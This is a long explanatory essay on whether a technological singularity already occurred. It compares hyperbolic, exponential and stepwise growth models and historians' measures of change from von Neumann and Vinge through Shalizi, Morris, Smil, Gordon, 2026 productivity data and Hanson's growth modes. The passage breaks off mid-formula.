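# Has technology already produced a singularity? Comparing the pace of change from antiquity to the twentieth century

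## What counts as a break, and how the pace of change is measured

Most writing on the technological singularity places it in the future, at a point past which technology changes human life so much that earlier experience no longer helps anyone foresee what comes next. Some writers think this description already fits something in the past. In 1750 most people farmed, and nobody travelled on land faster than a horse could carry them. Two centuries later there were jet aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear weapons. Whether this change was a singularity, or even a break, depends on how one defines the words and what one measures. Here, a break means a change in the level, growth rate or kind of human capability that one would not have expected from the earlier trend.

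### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, a fellow mathematician and computing pioneer, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Ulam wrote that this progress gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. His account is a single undated sentence of paraphrase, and it leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957) include Ulam's admission that the draft was "written in haste". In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not settle towards any value, not even infinity. Both men would have known this, but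 one sentence is too little to tell whether either of them meant the word in this sense.

Von Neumann's own essay, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), is better evidence of his views. He argued that the industrial revolution had run into the finite size of the earth. Because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, faster machines had mostly let people do larger things over wider areas in the same time, rather than do things in less time. That kind of growth needs room, and the room was running out. In a later passage, which the post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces, he attributed the crisis to "the rapidity of progress" and added that a wider area of operations could no longer absorb further acceleration. His argument does not involve any greater-than-human intelligence. He thought the crisis was already developing in the 1940s and traced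 parts of it to 1914.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its present meaning. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints a passage from January 1983 in which Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

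Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he chose the word "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity fails, and physics, where it means a place where the rules change profoundly. He did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

Later writers added more meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine and identified three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superhuman minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasizes speed. His 2005 book, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes a coming period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly.

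People often confuse these senses, which contradict each other in their strong forms, as the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a short piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Some people use a smooth curve to predict when a future machine will arrive. Anyone who believes that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do can't keep relying on that curve once such a mind exists. Progress would also depart from the curve if smarter minds sped up the creation of still smarter ones.

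Unpredictability alone is close to useless as a standard for judging historical change. Nobody in 1200 foresaw printed Bibles or the conquest of the Americas, just as nobody in 1700 foresaw the telegraph, yet few would call the later Middle Ages a singularity.

### Three tests

Three other tests do separate the cases. The growth test is whether the growth rate changed by more than the earlier trend implied. The ability test is whether a particular ability leapt ahead of its own trend. The agent test is whether the kind of agent doing the thinking changed.

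*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from the research group AI Impacts, offers a scale for the ability test. It measures each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose 120 units at once, the discontinuity would be 120 years.

An event can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a clear leap in ship size. But it had no visible effect on the growth of the world economy, and ordinary human engineers designed it.

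The Industrial Revolution has a stronger claim on the growth test. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, up to 1700. He then used the model to simulate many possible paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile of those paths, and when he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th. So the nineteenth century passes the growth test, if one trusts the early data. It fails the agent test, because the people who built railways had the same sort of brain as earlier people. That failure rules it out as a singularity by Vinge's standard, though von Neumann's argument does not depend on the agent test.

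Vinge considers the rise of humankind a closer parallel to superhuman intelligence than printing, farming or fire, and it passes the agent test if anything in the past does. Its effect on growth is very hard to discern. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, starts from an estimate of 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE, some thirty thousand years or more after the date Roodman gives for the evolution of language. The population still took nearly three thousand years to triple. A new kind of agent can therefore appear without causing explosive growth that anyone alive at the time would notice.

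### Exponential, hyperbolic and stepwise growth

The growth test takes some mathematics, because "the growth rate rose" and "the trend broke" are different claims. Let *x* be the thing that grows, people or output, and suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x^{1+b}$$

The left side is the increase per year. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *b* sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, $k\,x^{b}$. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the same equation but writes the exponent as *r* instead of 1 + *b*.

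If *b* is −1, the increase is the same every year and growth is linear. If *b* is 0, the percentage rate is constant and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/*k*. If *b* is above 0, the percentage rate rises with size and growth is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes $2^{-b}$ times as long as the one before it.

With *b* = 1, that factor is one half. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and the total never passes 2,000 years, no matter how many doublings follow. The curve therefore reaches infinity in year 2,000, which is its mathematical singularity. Starting from *x* = 1, the formula is *x* = 2,000/(2,000 − *t*). The table compares this curve with an exponential that has the same first doubling, and with stepwise growth, in which the doubling time drops from 1,000 years to 100 in year 1,500.

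| Year | Hyperbolic (*b* = 1) | Exponential | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,500 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,750 | 8 | 3.4 | 16 |
| 1,875 | 16 | 3.7 | 38 |
| 2,000 | infinite | 4 | 91 |

Any value of *b* above zero, not just 1 or higher, leads to infinity at a finite date, as Roodman stressed in a comment on the forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He put *b* at about 0.55 for gross world product since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling would take about 68% as long as the last, so if the first took 1,000 years, gross world product would reach infinity after roughly 3,150 years.

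Doubling times can keep shrinking, however, without producing a singularity. Ord gives the example of growth at the rate *x* log *x*, which outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Its doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series is infinite. Popular writing tends to treat "faster than exponential" and "heading for a singularity" as the same claim.

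Sandberg and Ord both treat the date when a hyperbolic model predicts infinite people or goods as a sign that the model must stop working by then, because some limit or new process will have taken over. Until the model breaks down, a hyperbola can still describe the past better than an exponential does.

There is a simple check for the *b* = 1 case, which Yakovenko borrows from physics. If population follows *N* = *C*/(*t*ₛ − *t*), where *t*ₛ is the infinite date and *C* a constant, then 1/*N* equals (*t*ₛ − *t*)/*C*. Plotted against the calendar, that is a straight line running down to zero at *t*ₛ. An exponential plotted the same way flattens out and never touches zero. The check can also expose a break, as a kink in the line. Yakovenko finds one at about 1693, where the speed of population growth roughly quadruples. (Mathematicians call the infinity at *t*ₛ a pole. It is not an essential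 singularity, so if von Neumann did mean the term strictly, this is not the curve he had in mind.)

In stepwise growth, *b* stays at zero and *k* changes. The economist Robin Hanson describes economic history this way, as a few long growth modes, each with its own roughly constant exponential rate. Each switch takes less time than the economy took to double in the old mode. Output in such a history never becomes infinite at a finite date.

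Whether a rise in growth counts as a break depends on the trend it is compared with. In a stepwise history, every change of *k* is a break. On a hyperbola, the growth rate rises every year without a break, because the early part of the curve already implies the rest. The rise in growth between 1700 and 1900 can therefore be a break from an exponential trend but fit a hyperbolic one. Roodman's percentiles are some evidence of a break, because 1820 came out high against a trend that was already accelerating.

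Exponential growth has no "knee", or point where it turns from slow to fast, although people often claim to see one. Shifting an exponential curve in time has the same effect as stretching it vertically, so any two sections covering equal lengths of time have the same shape, apart from their vertical scale. The apparent bend comes from how the graph is scaled. When the vertical axis is set to fit the latest value, the curve looks flat until it reaches perhaps a tenth of its full height, which happens 3.3 doublings before the end of the chart. If the quantity doubles every 20 years, the bend appears about 66 years before the end, whether the chart ends in 1900 or in 2000.

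In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues that where an exponential curve seems to turn vertical depends on where the chart ends. Extending the chart by a decade makes the part that looked vertical look flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the end. This argument is sound for exponential curves but not for hyperbolic ones, which go to infinity at a date set by the data, however the axes are drawn.

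Roodman plots a single series of gross world product in three ways, and its shape depends on the scale. On ordinary axes, the series looks like a hockey stick. With a logarithmic vertical axis, on which exponential growth is a straight line, it still bends upwards. When the horizontal axis is also logarithmic, measuring time back from 2047, the year in which the model's output becomes infinite, the points lie almost on a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples".

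### What historians measure, and what each measure misses

Population has the longest record of any measure. For most of history it was also a fair proxy for technology, because better farming increased the population but barely raised incomes. That link no longer holds. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, while output growth has slowed much less. A historian who relied on population alone would conclude that progress began to falter in the late 1960s.

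Roodman chose gross world product as a better sign of a society's capacity to innovate. Before about 1800, however, the series mostly reflects population. The estimate for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. In later centuries, the series measures the value of new products poorly. A course of antibiotics that saves a child's life is counted at the few dollars it costs, and there is no earlier price to compare it with because nobody in 1850 could have bought it at any price.

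Economists who want to isolate technology use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. If output rises and the inputs do not, something else must explain the gain. But the figure includes everything the inputs don't explain, from better machines to good weather and errors in the data. Calculating it also requires records of hours worked and capital in use, which hardly any place has for the centuries before industry.

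Measures of physical performance, such as speed, height, weight or range, avoid prices and suit the ability test well. However, they describe only the best single example, not how many people benefited. The results also depend heavily on which measure is chosen. No building surpassed the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, so measuring progress by building height would show none in Greece or Rome.

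Counts of inventions or turning points are meant to cover everything at once, and they are probably the weakest measure. Sandberg notes that people know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, and that a compiler can unknowingly pick cases that fit an expectation. Even when people agree on a list, they can draw different conclusions from it. The physicist Theodore Modis collected turning points from many sources and fitted them to an S-shaped curve on which the present lies about halfway. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of fundamental change doubles every decade.

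Change within one lifetime is the least exact measure, but perhaps the closest to what people mean by a singularity. An economy that doubles every thousand years grows by about 5% in seventy years, which nobody would notice among the wars and bad harvests. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace it would grow about thirteenfold in seventy years. But under steady exponential growth, output multiplies by the same factor in every generation, so the feeling of living in uniquely fast times is not evidence that growth has sped up. Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a matching error about the future, in which people expect roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lives. The amount of change in a lifetime also depends on place. A Lancashire weaver and a Sichuan farmer, both born in 1770, would have given very different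 answers in old age about whether the world had changed.

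## The view that the great break came between 1800 and 1970

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity "has happened". In physics, an event's past light-cone is everything that could already have affected it. Shalizi identified the singularity with the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, which historians date from about 1789 to the First World War, and wrote that it "was over by the close of 1918". His post is only a few hundred words long, and he introduced the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", but several historians have gathered much better evidence for it than he offered.

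### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi listed six things that people expect of a future singularity and wrote "Check" after each one.

The first item on the list is technology that grows exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses can't extrapolate far ahead. This does little to settle the question, because most periods have been unpredictable, and exponential growth that has already begun only continues an existing trend. If there was a break, it came when that growth started.

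On this view, human life went through a vast and disorienting change between 1800 and 1970, extending to ecology, mentality and social organization, and the evidence for it is overwhelming. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) lists the work most people have always done: hunting, farming, herding, spinning, weaving, digging and smelting. In the richest places, only a small and shrinking minority still does such work, and most of them do it by controlling machines.

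Shalizi also counts the "annihilation of the age-old constraints of space and time" as part of the singularity. Railways and the telegraph fit his dates, but much of the change came later. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson, who also thinks the singularity is past, describes changes in his mother's life in western Kentucky, almost all of which happened after 1918. When she was a girl, the trip to the nearest city, thirty miles away, took a night by steamboat. The family made it once a year, when the tobacco crop was sold. A Ford later cut the journey to an hour, and by middle age she could fly to New York in three hours.

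The "embrace of the fusion of humanity and machines" is the hardest item to believe, unless "embrace" means enthusiasm, which was plentiful. In a 1904 letter quoted in a review in American Scientist (2007), the historian Henry Adams described himself as a "howling, steaming, exploding, Marconiing, radiumating, automobiling maniac". But Adams was still physically separate from the machines he used.

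The last two items belong together and are the original part of the post. Shalizi argues that vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people arose in the nineteenth century, and that these systems have an implacable drive to expand. He means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, public and private. He chose "drive" as the least bad word, because "agenda" or "purpose" would make the systems sound too much like people. These two items are the only ones on the list that bear on whether a new kind of agent appeared.

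DeLong agrees with Shalizi about the event but thinks it took much longer. Before 1800, he argues, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the start, and a historian had to cover perhaps 500 years to make economic change the main story. Since about 1750, in his account, economic change has driven the rest of history. He divides this period into a first stage, from 1750 to 1870, when the British Industrial Revolution opened up the possibilities, and a second, from 1870 to 2010, when the richest countries set the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to grow into. In a newer introduction to the same essay, he dates "the real singularity" to 1776–1914, which is closer to Shalizi's dating.

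The change was far from over in 1918, or even in 2013, by DeLong's own figures. He estimated that at least a quarter of the world's 7.2 billion people still lived in ways hard to distinguish from those of their pre-industrial ancestors, and that only 5% lived in countries with an average income above $40,000 a year. Shalizi's end date makes sense only if the singularity was the discovery of a new way of living and did not include its spread.

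Bisson goes further and says the curve has already flattened. It began to rise 500 years ago, he says, with print and the voyages to America, steepened slowly until the 1850s, and shot up around 1900. Since then, he argues, people have mostly refined what they had. He writes that the Saturn V rocket was already "in the Wright Flyer", and the iPod in the Victrola, an early record player. This is a poor test of whether an invention is only a refinement, because almost every invention has an ancestor, as the Wright Flyer had in the kite.

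Bisson also wrote that computers would never tell people anything that people hadn't told them to tell, but this claim has not held up. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the US Federal Reserve, cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, as an example of AI speeding up research.

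### What the historians measured

Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian at Stanford, made the broadest attempt to measure the change. His *Social Development* (2010) scores societies on their ability to get things done, from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. The index combines energy captured per person, organization, war-making capacity and information technology. Each of the four is worth up to 250 points, with the full 250 given for the highest level any society had reached by 2000, so the maximum total is 1,000.

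Organization is the easiest part of the index to follow. In a talk about the index in *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), Morris explained that he used the population of the largest city as a stand-in for organization. Tokyo, with 26.7 million people in 2000, scored the full 250 points, so each point represents 106,800 residents. London had 6.6 million people in 1900 and scored 61.8.

Morris scored only the most developed area in each of two traditions. His "West" begins in southwest Asia and moves over time to the Mediterranean, northwestern Europe and North America. His "East" begins in China and later includes Japan.

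| Year | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 43.3 | 34.2 |
| 1000 | 30.3 | 41.6 |
| 1500 | 33.4 | 39.2 |
| 1700 | 41.0 | 45.3 |
| 1800 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| 1900 | 170.2 | 71.1 |
| 2000 | 906.4 | 564.8 |

Morris's score for the West in 1800 was only 17% higher than his score for the Roman Empire. It then more than tripled by 1900 and rose another fivefold by 2000. That is eighteenfold growth in two centuries, compared with about twelvefold between 14,000 BCE and 1800. Morris believes his scores are probably within 10% of the truth, and even errors several times that size would not remove the jump after 1800.

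Morris stops short of calling it a complete break. He notes that, on a logarithmic scale, development had been rising at an increasing rate for most of the time since the Ice Age, so he treats the period since 1800 as an extreme case of growth that was thousands of years old. This is a fair reading of the whole series, but it fits the last two millennia less well. The West's score fell after Rome and did not return to the Roman level until some time in the eighteenth century. Someone with only the figures up to 1700 would have had little reason to expect the growth of the nineteenth century.

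The index is less helpful on which of the two centuries mattered more. War-making and information technology together gave the West less than one point out of 50.6 in 1800, so for most of history the index mainly measures energy and city size. In the twentieth century, with nuclear weapons and computers, those two parts supplied two-thirds of the West's gain. Counting only energy and city size, the Western score rose 3.3-fold in the nineteenth century and 2.5-fold in the twentieth. By that count, Shalizi was right to choose the nineteenth century, at least for the West. The Eastern score rose by only 43% in the nineteenth century and then eightfold in the twentieth.

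The energy scientist Vaclav Smil places the break in a much narrower period, 1867–1914, which he calls the "greatest technical discontinuity in history" in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005). He uses "discontinuity" broadly, for a whole era rather than a jump on one measure. The 1870s brought the telephone, photographic film and the first light bulbs. The 1880s, which Smil considers the peak decade, brought power stations, electric motors, steam turbines, the gramophone, cars and aluminium production. Around the same time, chemists learned to fix nitrogen from the air, which made synthetic fertilizer and explosives possible.

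Some of his evidence concerns efficiency. In a passage quoted in Resilience's *Are we there yet?* (2016), he reports that large stationary steam engines turned 6–10% of their fuel's energy into work in the 1860s and 12–15% after 1900. Replacing small steam engines with electric motors typically raised overall efficiency more than fourfold, a much bigger gain than decades of improvement had brought to large steam engines.

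Smil also imagines two people carried forward in time. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who died in 1794, would find the world of 1910 full of wonders he could not explain. Thomas Edison, brought from the first decade of the twentieth century to 2005, would understand most of the machines in front of him. The comparison is reasonably fair because the two trips cover similar spans, and Edison probably would understand most of the machines in a kitchen or a car factory. It is harder to believe that he would understand a nuclear reactor, a microchip or a gene sequencer, which depend on physics and biology that nobody knew in 1905.

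The American Scientist review also criticizes Smil's first volume for leaving out the First World War. The engines, explosives and chemicals he describes made industrial-scale killing possible, and the reviewer sees the war as the logical, if disastrous, culmination of the story. Perhaps Shalizi had something similar in mind when he chose 1918, though he gave no reason.

The economist Robert Gordon studied when these inventions reached ordinary people. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calls 1870–1970 the "special century" and thinks nothing like it can happen again. US output per hour of work grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, by 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, and by 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, growth of 2.82% a year quadruples output per hour, while either of the other rates roughly doubles it. Education and extra capital per worker contributed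 about the same in all three periods, so the faster growth in the middle period came from total factor productivity, which grew almost three times as fast then as in the other two.

A review of Gordon's book in The New York Review of Books tested this with a second set of figures. Growth also slowed after 1970 in these figures, from 1.7% a year in 1890–1970 to 1.0% in 1970–2014. But the rise between the first period and the second was smoother, so the evidence for the fall after 1970 is stronger than the evidence for the sharp peak before it.

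Smil and Gordon seem to disagree about dates, since Smil emphasizes inventions made before 1914 and Gordon emphasizes the fastest growth, which came after 1920. The history of electric power explains much of the gap. In early factories, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. As Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee, drawing on work by the economic historian Paul David and others, the largest gains came only once firms had learned to reorganize the factory. A break in technique can thus take a generation or more to appear in output. The same lag may apply to the original Industrial Revolution, since economic historians have revised Britain's early growth rates downwards.

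### One household at fifty-year intervals

National averages don't show what it was like to live through the change, so the table describes an ordinary American home from 1870 to 2020. The figure for infant deaths in 1890 is Gordon's, and the other numbers are rounded from US census and health records.

| | 1870 | 1920 | 1970 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Candles, kerosene lamps | Electric in about a third of homes | Electric in nearly all | Electric, with far less power |
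| Water | Carried from a well or pump | Piped in many towns, rarely on farms | Piped, with an indoor bathroom | Much the same |
| Fastest ordinary trip | Train | Train | Jet aircraft | Jet aircraft, no faster |
| News and company | Letters, newspapers | Telephone in about a third of homes | Telephone, radio, colour television | Internet, smartphone, video calls |
| Babies who died before age one | More than 1 in 5 (1890) | About 1 in 12 | 1 in 50 | About 1 in 185 |

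The first fifty years changed what was possible, but in 1920 two-thirds of homes still had no electric light. Most families felt the change between 1920 and 1970, when the wires, pipes and cars reached them. New technology could spread quickly. The share of American households with a radio rose from 10% in 1925 to 68% ten years later, according to *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank.

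A visitor from 1920 would need instruction in almost every room of a 1970 house, while a visitor from 1970 could cook, wash, heat a home and drive in 2020 without much help, and would be lost only when using a screen. Gordon similarly argues that, across the economy, progress since 1970 has been dazzling within the narrow sphere of entertainment, communication and information, but slower in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions.

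The bottom row complicates this, because infant deaths fell by about three-quarters between 1920 and 1970 and by nearly three-quarters again between 1970 and 2020. The rates of improvement were similar, but the earlier fall saved between six and seven babies in every hundred, while the later one saved between one and two. Much of the argument over whether progress has slowed comes from people switching between the rate of improvement and the number of lives saved.

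### Has the pace fallen since 1970?

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) argues for this view from his own family's experience. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less progress than his parents did, let alone his grandparents. He also rejects the usual evidence for acceleration, a chart of productivity that is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He thinks the chart reflects the spread of capitalism, whose new markets and finer division of labour raise output without any new technology.

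Lists like Nordmann's depend on who writes them. One reader commented that he had started out sharing Nordmann's view but gave it up as he listed what had changed since 1957, including pacemakers, shipping containers, MRI scanners and nearly painless dentistry. Nordmann's list has an advantage because the examples from his grandmother's life are large changes with short names.

The geographer Danny Dorling (2020), in *The Pace of Change*, also thinks that change was faster in his grandparents' time, which ran from the first aeroplane to the Moon landing. He suggests one possible reason is that inventors now have more to learn before they can contribute. He cites a study that found the average age at which they start contributing rose from 23 to 31 over the twentieth century. If this continues, people might eventually spend their whole careers catching up. But the argument assumes that humans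 have to do all the learning, and AI that can settle open problems in mathematics weakens that assumption.

In a 2005 article, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, took some 7,200 innovations from a reference history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. He estimated that by 2005 it had fallen to seven important innovations per billion people a year, about the same as in 1600. His projection that it would fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024 looks absurd in 2026.

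The list may undercount recent innovations, because editors need time to recognize what matters and may split an old breakthrough into several entries while giving a recent one a single line. Dividing by population is a bigger problem, because the result measures how inventive the average person is rather than how fast the world changes. Huebner's rate was the same in 1600 and 2005, at seven innovations per billion people a year. But the world's population grew from about 550 million to 6.5 billion, so the number of innovations rose from roughly four a year to about 45. A person alive in 2005 therefore saw nearly twelve times as many innovations arrive each year as a person in 1600.

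In their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity instead of using lists. They defined it as the growth rate of some output divided by the number of researchers working to produce it. ITIF reports their finding that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

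This is the best evidence that something has become harder, but it doesn't show that change has become slower. Chips kept doubling in density for decades because companies kept hiring more people to work on them. The pace falls only when the number of researchers stops growing fast enough to make up for the difficulty. That is likely to happen at some point if all the researchers are human, since world population growth left its hyperbolic path around 1960. But Carollo and colleagues report that AI tools already seem to be speeding up research and development in general. This speedup amounts to a new supply of researchers.

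Patents offer a check on the invention counts. Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy compared the text of millions of US patents going back to the 1840s. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if its wording differed from that of earlier patents but resembled that of later ones, which suggests that others built on it. With this method, nobody has to choose the famous inventions by hand. They found three waves of breakthroughs, in the later nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and from the 1980s onwards. The first two fit Smil's and Gordon's accounts well. The third counts against Bisson's flattened curve, though patent law and the habits of patent lawyers also changed in the 1980s, and a measure based on wording doesn't distinguish a breakthrough in phone software from one in sanitation.

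The output figures themselves may also understate growth since 1800. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus calculated the price of light itself, rather than of candles, lamps and fuel. He estimated that in 1800 an ordinary worker had to work about 5.4 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light that an old 75-watt bulb gives in an hour. By 1992 it took less than half a second. Conventional price indices missed nearly all of this fall because they treated each new lamp as a separate product, and statisticians never compared its light with that of the lamp before it. Nordhaus put the resulting error at a factor of about 900 to 1,600 over the whole period. If anything similar is true of other goods, real output has grown far more since 1800 than the statistics show.

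The gains that GDP misses help the case for a great break after 1800. Whether they also help the case against a slowdown after 1970 depends on when the errors were largest, which is disputed. RAND, the US research organization, points out that search engines, social media and chatbots are free to use, so GDP largely omits their value. Gordon replies that the older omissions were larger. The United States had no consumer price index for cars before 1936, and GDP has never included the value of running water or fewer child deaths. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that adding the value of longer lives was enough to triple the growth rate of US output per person between 1900 and 1950.

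Simple arithmetic supports Gordon. If the slowdown were an illusion, American output per hour in 2014 would have to have been about two-thirds higher than measured, which is the difference between 44 years of growth at 2.82% and at 1.62%. Free maps and video calls are valuable, but probably not enough to fill that gap. The gap would be even larger if the statistics also missed gains before 1970.

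### Productivity in 2026

American productivity growth has picked up since Gordon wrote. It ran at about 1.5% a year through the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995–2004 (Syverson 2026). From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 it averaged 2.3% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is slightly above the 2.2% average since 1947 and well above the 1.2% that Gordon forecast for 2015–2040. The comparison with his forecast is rough, because his figures cover the whole economy and the bureau's leave out farms and government. Gordon has a $400 bet on this decade's growth with Erik Brynjolfsson, a more optimistic economist (Marketplace 2025), and Brynjolfsson is ahead so far.

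Whether technology caused the pickup is less clear. Labour productivity can rise because people have better methods, but also because they have more equipment or work their existing equipment harder. Fortune (2026) reported in May that total factor productivity had grown weakly since a surge after the pandemic, although labour productivity was rising well. The same split appeared in the mid-1990s, early in the internet boom. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a more sceptical analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the apparent technology boom disappears once one adjusts for hours or for how intensively firms use their capacity. Carollo and colleagues think that the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread and that AI's own effect on aggregate productivity is still small.

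Jason Furman, who chaired the US Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, takes a similar view. In a July 2026 interview that Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai, he guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. In November, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, wrote that signs of higher productivity from AI are visible "if you squint" but are "debatable and not large". He argues that AI has so far affected the economy mainly through spending on data centres and rising share prices.

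Small gains at this stage are little evidence of whether AI is a major technology, since electric power also produced small gains early on and a minor technology would too. Furman forecasts that US productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Fifty years at 2.5% would raise output per hour 3.4-fold. If he is right, even a successful AI boom would fall short of the gains Americans saw between 1920 and 1970.

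### Was it the kind of change Vinge meant?

The main objection to this view is that rapid change alone does not amount to a singularity. Vinge's standard requires superhuman intelligence, so under it electric light, antibiotics and a fourfold rise in output per hour are only technical riches. However fast the change was, people made it, and other people could learn to understand it.

Smil's time travellers are better evidence for the objection than for his own view. Lavoisier would have been astonished in 1910, but with a few years of teaching, a chemist of his ability could probably have understood most of what he saw. The gap is even smaller for less skilled work. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Gordon discusses, imagines moving workers from the fourteenth century into today's service jobs, such as cooking, cleaning and serving food, and thinks that many would need very little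 training.

Morris, whose index provides some of the strongest evidence for a jump after 1800, expects the real transformation to come from machines. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we’re heading for an intelligence explosion*, he denied that innovation is slowing down. He said new technologies are bringing about an evolutionary change in what it means to be human, and that this change does not yet show in the growth figures. He compared people's understanding of a future machine intelligence to his horses' understanding of what he and his wife do, which is a far wider gap than Lavoisier would have faced in 1910.

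The best reply returns to Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies. Vinge cared about superhuman minds because they would create a world that people no longer understand or direct. Shalizi argues that large impersonal systems had already done so. A market price depends on what millions of people know and want, and none of them could have calculated it alone. A large railway company or a ministry of war coordinated more than anyone inside it could follow. Such systems grew abruptly in the nineteenth century, if the size of the largest city is any guide to organization. The Western score for city size in Morris's index rose more than sevenfold between 1800 and 1900, faster than energy use.

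This partly supports Shalizi's claim. Rome and medieval China also had markets and officials, so the novelty lay in scale and reach. He also concedes that the new systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Most importantly, they lack the feedback that makes Vinge's scenario explosive, in which smarter minds design still smarter ones. A bureaucracy can hire more clerks and give them telephones and filing cabinets, but it can't make the next generation of clerks cleverer than the last, and in 1900 people still had to make every decision at the speed of human thought.

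## The view that growth has jumped in steps: foraging, farming, industry

Robin Hanson treats the Industrial Revolution as the latest of several jumps in growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided human history into three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each of which grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. In his view, everything else in the history books, from writing to the printing press, either mattered little to growth or helped keep a mode going. Restating this view in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson wrote that the causes of all the changes in growth rate so far "can be counted on the fingers of one hand".

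### Fitting two million years

The figures here come from Hanson's May 2000 revision. He started with DeLong's (1998) series for world product, which was based largely on population estimates, and replaced its oldest figures with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. That left 54 data points, each expressed as the number of people the world's output could have supported at subsistence.

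Hanson first tried a sum of exponentials. Each term starts small and grows at its own constant rate, and the largest term at any time determines the whole economy's growth rate. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

One of the four terms doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson could not say what it represented, but he suspected it was there only because simply adding the terms made the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

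His second fit therefore replaced addition with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) combination. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, the total is

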